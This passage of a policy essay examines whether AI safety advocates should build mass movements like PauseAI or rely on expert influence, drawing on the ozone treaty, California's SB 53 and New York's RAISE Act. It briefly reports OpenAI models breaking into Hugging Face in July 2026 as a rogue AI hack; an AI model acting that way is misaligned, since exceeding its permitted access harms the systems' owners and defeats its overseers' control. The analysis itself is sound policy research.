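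Six months later, Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. His demands had moved towards catastrophic risk since March, which counts against the idea that populists must drift away from it. But neither bill has been through serious negotiation, which is when Leicht expects the trade-offs to hurt.

Some campaigners want the AI safety movement to join the populists. themayadecline (2026), in *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, argues that the fight for AI safety is fundamentally a fight to check corporate power, and that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction will also reduce profits. The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026), a column about the conference where Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke, calls anti-establishment fury the most powerful force in American politics.

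Rules that cost AI companies money don't necessarily make AI safer, even though strong safety rules would probably cost them money. Leicht gave ChinaTalk a good example. If unemployment reached 10%, voters would demand that companies stop putting AI into workplaces, and the companies could obey while still building stronger systems in private. That would be a win for people worried about jobs but would do very little for people worried about losing control of AI.

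PauseAI's shared charter and revocable licence should stop a local leader from turning a chapter into a campaign against data centres, but they cannot change what the members care about. If the PauseAI Australia director is right that about half of those who join care much more about other harms, a government could satisfy many of them with a retraining fund, and they might then stop campaigning.

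Tight control of a movement's message also makes it less revealing of the members' views, which matters because politicians treat a movement as evidence of what voters want. PauseAI's recruiting adds to this problem. Its 2026 campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", uses worries about work to start conversations about catastrophe, much as Leicht predicted a movement would have to.

Some readers of da Rui and Fournes feared that public anger might produce a regulator that the AI companies would come to control. It might then protect the largest developers from competition, as critics say the Interstate Commerce Commission did for American railways. Another reader replied that any regulator runs this risk, whoever campaigned for it. That seems right, so the railway example is more a reason to draft the law carefully than a reason not to build a movement.

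### When organised support looks fake

Astroturfing means presenting a campaign organised by funders as spontaneous. Leicht believes public support for AI regulation is valuable because politicians think it is genuine. That support helped persuade the Senate to reject a ban on state AI laws in 2025, and he doubts it would have had the same influence if safety funders had spent the previous months organising the populist right. He says Trump administration officials already watch where safety groups get their money.

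The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses people from the Center for AI Safety of building a fake grassroots movement to infiltrate the right. The article is openly hostile and unreliable about the group it attacks, but it shows how opponents can use a shared employer or donor against a movement. Some of the organising is also public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes content creators in Berkeley getting advice on how to warn their audiences about rogue AI.

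Opponents of regulation face similar charges. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes Acutus, a website that attacked PauseAI under the byline of a journalist who apparently does not exist.

Supporters can be genuine even when organisers are paid. Unions pay organisers, for example, and union members still vote. Better tests of support are whether the organisers disclose their funders and whether the supporters would stay if the money stopped. PauseAI does fairly well on the second test because it has run mostly on volunteers. Leicht could reply that politicians rarely look that closely and will go by appearances.

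Researchers can still only guess how much an accusation of astroturfing harms a movement. They could find out by adapting Wouters and Walgrave's experiment, in which politicians watched news items about a march. They could tell half the politicians that a foundation had paid the organisers, then compare how seriously each half took the crowd.

### What radicals do to moderates

Radicals can help moderates on the same issue by making them look more reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole cause look unhinged. Researchers call either result a radical flank effect. Most of the evidence comes from causes other than AI risk, and much of it is encouraging. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that moderate civil rights organisations received more outside money as radical Black groups became prominent in the 1960s.

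In two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that support for a moderate group rose when a radical group in the same movement used tactics such as destroying property. A radical agenda did not have this effect. In Britain, Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed people before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway around London. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The British finding is a correlation, and several of that study's researchers worked for Social Change Lab, which is partly funded by supporters of protest.

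Violence is riskier. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) compared nonviolent campaigns around the world and found that an armed group on the same side brought no overall benefit and tended to reduce participation.

PauseAI makes a radical demand but uses polite methods. If the experiments are a guide, its marches should do little to make other safety groups look moderate. They should not do those groups much harm either, provided people can tell the groups apart. Leicht doubts the public can, because few people know the field and many of its organisations share funders.

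An argument among da Rui and Fournes's readers suggests he has a point. One warned that the public would credit or blame PauseAI for whatever PauseAI US did, however often the two explained that they were separate. Another complained that the head of PauseAI US had repeatedly made personal attacks on fellow safety advocates, and refused to fund the group while she was associated with it. This reader also refused to fund the federation while it shared the name and did not accurately describe how closely the two were linked at the start. A PauseAI US employee defended confronting people who take jobs at AI companies, arguing that they otherwise hear mostly praise. The federation's licence is little help here, because PauseAI US is outside the federation.

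Leicht also argued in March that a radical flank helps only if there are friendly moderates to benefit from it, and that there were none on AI. Two centrist Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, had rejected the data centre bill within hours, in terms that included "idiocy". The claim that AI had no friendly moderates looked less true by the autumn, when senators from both parties were negotiating over a duty for developers to prevent harm and Lori Trahan was planning her testing bill. The September alarm probably did more than the data centre bill to bring this about, but there are now moderates who want some protection against catastrophe.

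The most serious test came on 10 April 2026, when somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Transformer reports that the man police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, and Acutus used it to accuse safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism". A year earlier, the Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want the laboratories shut.

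This is the kind of ammunition Leicht warned about, though experts have not obviously lost access because of it. Five months after the attack, senators were in the news every day discussing a safety bill with them. Transformer draws the opposite lesson from the attack, that frightened people need an organised outlet or some will turn to violence. The suspect fits that argument poorly, since he had already found an organised group and was posting on its server.

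### Whether Leicht has revised his view

By the summer of 2026 Leicht had softened on some points but not on the main one. In April he wrote in *Seductive Salience* that a popular movement for a pause still "seems doomed to fail". He also gave a new reason to avoid publicity, arguing that once the public cares strongly about an AI issue, policy follows the general mood about prices and jobs more than the merits of the proposal. He therefore wanted to keep questions that need precise answers, such as safety rules for the most advanced systems, away from public attention for as long as possible.

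But he accepted that the public would take up some issues whatever experts did, and advised preparing good policies for them in advance. His opposition also depended on how the industry behaved, since he called it rational for supporters of regulation to stir up public interest if the companies refused every compromise. In the ChinaTalk interview he rejected an indefinite pause, arguing that no government would knowingly crash the stock market, but thought a modest, coordinated slowdown might work.

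In the same interview, he doubted that safety would become a big political issue, since he expected few scares short of an actual catastrophe. Within weeks, a resignation and a handful of break-ins put safety on front pages. He was more accurate in expecting politicians to find it very hard to turn alarm into good policy, as the Senate talks stalled before the end of September.

Leicht's alternative is a set of narrow groups, each speaking for people with their own stake in AI. He takes as a model Encode, which presents itself as a voice for young people and has worked on laws against AI-made images of child abuse. Such groups are hard to capture because each has a single cause, and a scandal in one need not damage the others. But a law against abusive images does nothing to keep an advanced system under control. Members of narrow groups have priorities other than controlling such systems,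 just as members of a broad coalition do, so Leicht's alternative has the same problem he sees in movements. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress will write its AI laws for whichever constituencies take part, and will leave out the concerns of safety advocates who stay away.

The CeSIA member made what may be the best argument for PauseAI, which is that some public movement on AI is coming anyway, over jobs or copyright if nothing else, so it is useful to have one group in it that cares mainly about catastrophe. The votes against data centres make it hard to dispute that such a movement is coming, and Leicht himself writes that nobody can fight salience. His warnings about money and credibility still give funders good reason not to try to steer the wider movement, but they are much less persuasive as reasons for PauseAI not to exist.

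### How much time remains

Da Rui and Fournes think that a movement has to be ready before a crisis. They use the writers Mark and Paul Engler's phrase "moment of the whirlwind" for a sudden surge of participation that briefly allows changes that had seemed impossible. September 2026 was at least a small one. PauseAI UK already existed and signed up tens of thousands of people, which a group founded that week could hardly have done. But the bill under discussion was in Washington, where supporters in London had no votes, and PauseAI US had a staff of three. The episode supports the advice to organise early, but it does not show that groups of this size can turn a crisis into a law.

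Organizers hope to reach critical mass in two to three years. Suppose a movement raises the chance of a good law by ten percentage points if it has three years to grow, but immediately loses experts some credibility, which lowers the chance by three points. If there is a 50% chance that dangerous systems arrive within those three years, the movement adds five points on average and subtracts three, so it is worth building. If the chance is 80%, it adds only two points and is not worth building. The break-even point is 70%.

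On these invented numbers, having less time is a reason not to start a movement, although the people who expect disaster soonest are often the keenest to build one. The size of the risk may motivate them more than its date. Someone who thinks the present course almost certainly ends in catastrophe sees little in it to protect, so the three-point loss shrinks towards zero. Leicht acknowledges that such people will take any progress they can get, however unreliable. He sees much more to lose, because he thinks the present course is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected, with several companies competing, hardware limiting the pace and democracies controlling most of the supply chain.

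Very short timelines would hurt Leicht's plan as well. He wants disclosure rules first, then independent audits, then narrow laws to fix the problems auditors find, and he expects this to take "months to years". If dangerous systems arrive before the process is finished, the outcome will depend mostly on what officials are willing to do in an emergency and which groups are already in place to press them.

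## How experts change policy without a mass movement

Leicht's alternative to a movement depends on experts persuading officials while most voters are focused on other issues. Experts have done this before. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and no mass movement had forced them to. In 2025 California and New York passed laws on catastrophic AI risk when protests over AI were still tiny. But companies also influenced these decisions, so it is hard to tell how much the experts achieved.

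### What an epistemic community is

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts with shared beliefs about causes and policy, on whom governments rely under uncertainty. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, listed four things its members share:

1. Values, which give them a reason to act.
2. Beliefs about what causes the problem, and therefore about which policies would reduce it.
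3. Standards for judging whether a claim in their field is sound.
4. A policy project, meaning a set of practical problems to which they all apply their expertise.

Other groups share only some of these. Economists, for example, use similar methods but want different things from government, while members of a campaign want the same thing but may disagree about how the problem works.

| | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Agreed body of knowledge | Common policy project |
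|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Profession or discipline | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interest group or social movement | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In the politics of whaling, for example, the scientists who studied whales were an epistemic community, the industry's managers were an interest group, and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition. Haas thought members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on.

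Experts gain influence when officials don't understand a problem well enough to know what they want. Often a crisis makes officials realise this and ask for advice, and experts can set off the crisis themselves by publishing an alarming discovery. The experts explain what is causing the problem, who would gain or lose from each response, and which responses would not work. Politicians still decide, but from a shorter list of options. Some experts take jobs in ministries and international bodies, where the rules and routines they establish can remain after they leave.

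Haas also noted that politicians may consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, spread the blame for it, or put off acting until it is somebody else's responsibility. When experts split into rival camps, politics tends to settle the question. Cross (2013) found in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research had looked at scientists, and at one case at a time. That research is therefore a poor guide to how often experts try to change policy and fail.

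### The treaty that protected the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Like an AI catastrophe, the danger was invisible and lay mostly in the future.

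American consumers reacted to CFCs before their government did, and soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. They could do this by buying a different deodorant, without joining a group or attending a meeting. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other companies followed, which put at risk up to a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, the largest producer. Federal agencies then proposed phasing out most aerosol uses.

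Interest then faded. By the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from more than 10% to 2–4%, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted the hole, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it, but the discovery ended the political stalemate. Christie, a historian of the episode, says the scientific consensus changed several times before the evidence against CFCs became overwhelming.

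By then some of the experts were in government. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, includes two senior State Department officials and a NASA physicist alongside Molina and Rowland. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas concluded that the community affected both the timing and strictness of regulation. He thought its greatest achievement was influencing the US government and DuPont, because their decisions changed the choices facing other governments and companies.

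DuPont's scientists helped to change its position on regulating CFCs. In June 1986 two of them used models much like those in a recent international assessment, and found that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer under almost every assumption they tried. Senior managers accepted this finding. That September DuPont publicly supported international limits, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production by 2000.

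Haas took DuPont's scientists as evidence that experts can stick to their findings even against their employer's immediate interests. But Maxwell and Briscoe show that DuPont had a commercial reason to listen to them. The collapse in aerosol sales had left American producers with too many factories and thin profits. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, but customers would not pay that while CFCs remained available, so international limits would create the market. DuPont was also well prepared for that market. It had spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s, and revived the programme in 1986 (Falkner, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, 2005).

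The aerosol boycott still mattered a decade later because it had made CFCs a business that DuPont could afford to lose. European producers had access to the same science but had kept their aerosol market, and they resisted limits for longer. Europe differed in other ways too, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the science alone was not enough.

The treaty also served the US government's interests. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the expected benefits to Americans were so much larger than the costs that the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country had. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases looked like a bad deal for Americans, and their government rejected it. Climate scientists had also reached a broad consensus, so agreement among experts can't explain why one treaty succeeded and the other did not. Still,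 officials could weigh the benefits of saving the ozone layer only because scientists had estimated them, so to some extent the experts had shown the government what its interests were.

Events in March 1988 are better evidence that experts had influence of their own. According to *Du Pont*, a paper by campaigners hostile to the company, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators on 4 March that the science did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether, though its commercial interests can hardly have changed much in the three weeks since Heckert's letter.

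### Whether AI safety researchers qualify

AI safety researchers share some values, since they all want to prevent a catastrophe, but they agree less about what might cause one. Some mainly fear that people will misuse AI, and others that AI will escape control. AI researchers in general disagree about how large the danger is. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at about 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put it at 10% or more. Opinion may have changed since, because AI has become far more capable.

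Haas's definition of an epistemic community does not require a whole profession to agree, so safety researchers could qualify even though AI researchers as a whole are divided. But legislators may not know which AI researchers specialise in safety, and opponents of regulation can find a distinguished computer scientist who thinks the fears are overblown.

The third criterion is the hardest to meet. Scientists could settle arguments about ozone by measuring it with satellites and balloons. AI researchers can test whether a model will deceive its users or help make a weapon, but they disagree about what such tests imply for more powerful systems. Haas would expect some finding to persuade safety researchers to withdraw from the debate, but it is unclear what that finding would be. A year without a disaster, for example, could happen whether the risk is small or large.

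Most AI experts support safety testing and better disclosure, but they are divided over a pause. That division may matter less than it seems. Adler (1992) found that the American experts behind nuclear arms control were several factions united against common rivals, yet their ideas became the basis of the treaty that limited missile defences.

Many AI safety researchers work for the companies that governments want to regulate. DuPont's scientists also worked for a company facing regulation, and they gave their managers unwelcome news. But employees of AI companies often own shares in them, which may tempt them to play down the danger. Sceptics suspect instead that they exaggerate it for commercial gain. Outsiders have trouble checking either suspicion, because only insiders can study models before the companies release them.

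For now, these researchers come close to being an epistemic community on testing and disclosure, but not on how likely a catastrophe is or whether to stop development. The laws passed so far mostly deal with disclosure.

### California's second attempt

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, in September 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, be able to shut them down promptly and submit to annual outside audits (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Prominent AI researchers had campaigned on both sides. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in July 2025 Wiener used their recommendations to expand a new bill, SB 53 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it that September.

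Haas's account would predict this, since a bill that divided the experts failed and SB 53, which was based on an expert report, passed. But SB 53 was also much weaker, so companies had less reason to fight it.

SB 53 imposes four main duties on certain developers of the most advanced models, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). They must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the same office. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law does not require state approval or an outside audit of models.

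Lobbyists had weakened the bill on its way through the legislature. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators traded away provisions on safety and liability. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell found that late amendments had also narrowed the group of employees the law protects if they report a danger.

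When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 did not cover the incident, and Wiener called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies on mandatory independent checks, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting.

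Supporters of the expert approach hope that a modest law will pass first and that legislators will strengthen it as they learn. So far, however, legislators have learned from a break-in that made headlines rather than from a safety report filed under the law.

### New York's law and Britain's institute

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul tried to scale the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its text with California's law (MultiState, 2026, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute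 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). She then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, Alex Bores.

The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the ban on dangerous releases and resembles California's law, but some of its rules are stricter. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the largest developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says this office can make rules. That power may be the most valuable part of the compromise, because the office's staff could respond to a new danger without waiting for legislators to pass another bill.

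Britain put experts inside government without passing a law. In November 2023 it launched the AI Safety Institute, which hired researchers from leading AI companies to test advanced models. Transformer credits it with inspiring a network of similar institutes around the world. The institute fits the part of Haas's account in which experts gain a permanent place in government. The Conservatives set it up, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious risks such as weapons and cybercrime. But companies give it access to their models voluntarily, and it can't stop them from releasing one.

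### Persuading legislators one at a time

ControlAI is testing how much a group can persuade legislators without mobilizing voters. Its staff request meetings with legislators, explain why many scientists think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask the legislators to publicly support binding rules. The staff are campaigners, so ControlAI is closer to an interest group than to an epistemic community, but it relies on the authority of experts.

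By early 2026 ControlAI had won about 100 endorsements by briefing more than 150 British lawmakers. Those who agreed to meet were probably more open to the message than the rest. Even so, the result suggests that some politicians will speak about extinction before constituents write to them about it.

A harder test would come if the government whipped its members to vote against a binding AI law, forcing those who had endorsed the campaign to choose between it and their party. ControlAI could test its briefings sooner by meeting willing lawmakers in a random order and checking whether those already briefed asked more parliamentary questions about AI than those still waiting.

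### When quiet favours business

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that organised business usually wins when the public is paying little attention. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, so politicians had little reason to learn the subject or oppose managers. Managers employed skilled lobbyists, sat on the working groups that drafted the rules, and understood the details better than most journalists and officials. They generally got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. Executive pay was different because it angered voters, so politicians could win support by opposing managers.

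Culpepper's argument is a serious problem for Leicht's approach, since lobbyists benefit from the same lack of public attention as experts do. Lobbyists also seem likely to outnumber the experts. Moses cites an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California. Both state laws lost important provisions after companies lobbied, in negotiations that few voters were following.

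Supporters of a quiet approach can reply that low public attention also lets officials act without a partisan fight. Britain's AI Safety Institute might not have survived the 2024 change of government if Labour had spent the campaign attacking it. California's SB 53 is weaker evidence, since Democrats dominate the state legislature and could have passed it alone.

Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much a measure would cost companies and whether they unite against it. Publishing a safety framework is cheap for a large developer, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. DuPont likewise broke with the rest of its industry over CFCs, in what Maxwell and Briscoe call a coalition of "the green and the greedy". In such cases, experts can succeed even with little public attention. A power to block the release of dangerous models would be expensive for every leading developer,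 so they would have good reason to oppose it together. Officials would also depend on them for information about the models, unless public bodies like Britain's institute employed enough experts.

Laws passed without a mass movement may still need public pressure to protect them. The 2025 proposal to block state AI laws would have threatened both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and even Leicht credits popular opposition with helping to defeat it. Public pressure does not guarantee a result either, as the stalled Senate talks of September 2026 show.

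Without a mass movement, a pause would be much harder to win than testing or disclosure rules. DuPont could give up CFCs because it expected to earn more from their replacements. AI companies have no such replacement for their most powerful models, so experts who want a pause cannot count on any company to split from the industry and support one.

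## Whether policy made without the public is legitimate and lasts

Few voters followed the negotiations that produced the AI safety laws in California and New York, but elected legislators passed both laws and elected governors signed them. Whether such laws have the public's authority is a separate question from whether they will last. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was the lawful act of an elected president, but his elected successor lawfully revoked it less than fifteen months later.

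### Two standards of legitimacy

The usual terms for discussing legitimacy come from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999). A policy has input legitimacy if the people it governs had a say in it, and output legitimacy if its results serve them. Elections provide input legitimacy, while a central bank, whose officials are unelected, relies mostly on output legitimacy.

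Legitimacy leads people to obey rules they dislike even when they could easily get away with breaking them. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) argues that policies need more legitimacy the more they burden people. A rule that seriously interferes with life, liberty or property needs a stronger justification than one that leaves nearly everyone better off. He also thinks that neither effectiveness nor democratic accountability can fully make up for a lack of the other.

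Policies against catastrophic AI risk will have difficulty earning output legitimacy (legitimacy based on results), because officials who impose costs to prevent a disaster cannot show that it would have happened otherwise. These officials therefore need the public's consent beforehand more than most officials do.

Schmidt, who also studies the European Union, adds throughput legitimacy, the quality of the process by which officials turn demands into decisions. British AI policy may be weak by this standard. A civil servant quoted in *UK Compass* described the government's advisory bodies as full of current and former staff of the leading AI companies, plus a few think tanks those companies fund. This is one person's account, but many Britons would probably believe it, since 68% of those in the survey thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations.

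### Whether the public has to authorise AI policy

The argument for public authorisation starts with the risk that AI companies are taking with everyone's lives. People who never agreed to that risk have a legitimate complaint even if it turns out well. The same principle applies to anyone who would stop the companies, because a few people would still be deciding for everybody, and a pause could delay medicines that would save lives.

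In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore wants more people to have a say before anyone makes the big decisions. She criticises a July 2026 statement, signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, for urging economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act while mentioning society only as a beneficiary.

But voters already authorise experts indirectly. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the AI Security Institute's 100-plus technical specialists let the government understand the risks without relying solely on the companies. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes a committee hearing on 30 November at which the prime minister read out part of a letter from the institute warning that companies were using AI to build their next models.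 Members of Parliament can question both politicians, and voters can remove them.

The institute's authority is still incomplete. Scharpf defends independent agencies on the grounds that legislation sets their aims and powers and that a later majority can take those powers away, but Parliament has not given the institute legal powers of this kind. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British regulation, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. A law granting these powers would make the institute stronger and more legitimate.

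The argument for authorisation counts more against the AI companies than against the experts, because the companies are trying to build superintelligence even though Congress has never voted on whether anyone may build it.

Polls give legislators good reason to think the public would approve of stricter rules, but they are a poor substitute for a public decision. Respondents don't hear the objections, and offering them a different alternative can reverse the result, as it did with the temporary ban. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, describes a September survey of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned for a new organisation that Alex Bores launched after losing his primary. Voters in both parties agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, but few people would side with the billionaires in that comparison. People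 can also want the right to decide something without wanting to spend much time on it, and AI came last among the 13 issues respondents were asked about.

A mass movement would also be only a small, self-selected part of the public. Even a million marchers would be fewer than one in fifty British adults. If an elected Congress passed a safety law that nobody had marched for, the law would be no less legitimate. Concern about legitimacy is therefore a reason to let elected bodies or voters decide, but only a weak reason to build a movement.

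### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a third way to involve the public. The Institute for Government describes it as a group of about 50 to 150 people, chosen by lottery, who learn about a subject, discuss it and decide what to recommend. Unlike a march, an assembly doesn't rely on people who volunteer themselves, and it gives participants more information than a poll does.

An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 shows how this can work for AI. The EPFL AI Center, at a technical university in Lausanne, obtained 7,000 random addresses from the national statistics office, balanced by age and sex. Forty citizens took part and produced 20 proposals. That is one participant for every 175 addresses, so participants may have been unusually interested in AI or had more free time that month than most people.

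British exercises have been looser. In March 2026 the University of Edinburgh gathered 99 people from different sectors for a day of discussion at 13 tables, but it did not choose them by lottery. The university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls the event a "stakeholder assembly". The university's *Governing the Future* (2026) makes 16 recommendations, including a standing citizens' assembly on AI that would also give children a voice. The university wrote the recommendations itself, drawing on the discussions, so they are weak evidence of what a cross-section of the public would decide.

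An earlier panel, with members from across England, met during the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, reports that the panel wanted a global governing body made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments, and a central role for citizens in British AI governance. Support for more public involvement is not very surprising from people who gave up their time to take part.

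In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) suggests that an assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable, set limits on emergency powers in advance, and judge afterwards whether officials kept to them. It could decide, for example, what evidence would justify forcing a company to withdraw a model, as the US government forced Anthropic to do in June 2026. Xiyue would not ask an assembly to work out why a system had failed, because that takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes access to secret information.

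Landemore's much larger plan would begin by consulting hundreds of millions of people through chatbots, because no government can reach so many so quickly. People would then deliberate with each other online, and national assemblies would eventually feed into a global one. She concedes that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, since chatbot users may not represent humanity and the models summarising their answers have biases. AI companies would also be running a consultation about their own conduct, so she wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly.

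In September, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) that an assembly could help to slow AI development. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters do best by cooperating to catch a stag, but each will settle for a hare if he doubts that the others will stay. They think companies and countries would likewise prefer to slow down together, but will race if they don't trust their rivals. Evaluators hired by the companies can't provide that trust, so Landemore and Tang want a body independent of companies and governments. Such an assembly might give a slowdown some moral authority. But it would still need inspectors to find out who was cheating, and it is hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing letting randomly chosen foreigners set the pace of its AI programme.

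Governments can also ignore assemblies. President Macron promised to pass on the French climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect because a referendum followed in 2018, and about two-thirds of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban.

*AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on lotteries and deliberation, and too little on publics that endure. The lack of an enduring public is a serious problem for anyone who wants an assembly's proposals to last, because the members go home once they have reported and may not return five years later to defend their work when a new government wants to undo it.

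### Why some reforms survive

Policy feedback is the effect an existing policy has on the politics that decide its future. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) shows that Social Security gave older Americans more money and free time, and a strong reason to vote and write to Congress, so they became the programme's most active defenders.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines what happened to American laws meant to help the general public at the expense of narrower interests after they passed. The public soon stops paying attention to such a law, while the groups that lost keep lobbying. Patashnik argues that a reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the old arrangements and if people or companies make investments that they would lose if it were undone. The 1986 tax reform removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but few people had much to lose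 if the tax code became complicated again, and later Congresses brought many breaks back.

Creating beneficiaries doesn't always protect a policy. Much of the investment encouraged by the 2022 climate law went to Republican districts, yet all but two House Republicans voted in 2025 to cut the law's subsidies.

### What happened to American AI policies

Biden's order made developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. Officials proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Safety groups and many Democrats supported the order, but it had no mass constituency to defend it. The companies had no reason to defend a reporting requirement, and the people it was meant to protect would not have noticed any immediate difference when it ended.

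The institutions that formed around the order lasted longer than its instructions. The US AI Safety Institute, which tested models for the Commerce Department, survived with a narrower mission and a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Federal agencies also kept their chief AI officers. As Patashnik's account would suggest, instructions were easier to cancel than organisations with staff and working relationships.

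State AI laws had stronger defenders. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators tied a version of this moratorium to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it did too little for children and artists. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

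The margin exaggerates how many senators strongly opposed the moratorium. Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it after the deal collapsed. But 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general did oppose it, because they did not want to lose their powers. Musicians in Tennessee, which Blackburn represents, could also have lost the protection of a 2024 state law against AI imitation of their voices. This looks like policy feedback, since an existing law had given a well-connected group a reason to oppose its repeal.

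Leicht credits popular opposition with helping to defeat the moratorium, but by his account PauseAI contributed very little to that opposition compared with Steve Bannon. The coalition mostly wanted to protect children, artists and the states' right to govern themselves, so it was no sign of a mass constituency concerned about catastrophic AI risk.

Opponents of state AI laws kept trying to override them. Republican leaders failed to get a similar provision into the annual defence bill in late 2025, and Trump issued an executive order against the state laws in December. A president cannot repeal a state law by himself, so the order left the decision to the courts and Congress. The Senate's draft safety bill of September 2026 would also have overridden state laws. Defenders of those laws had different aims, and some might have accepted this in exchange for a strong federal law.

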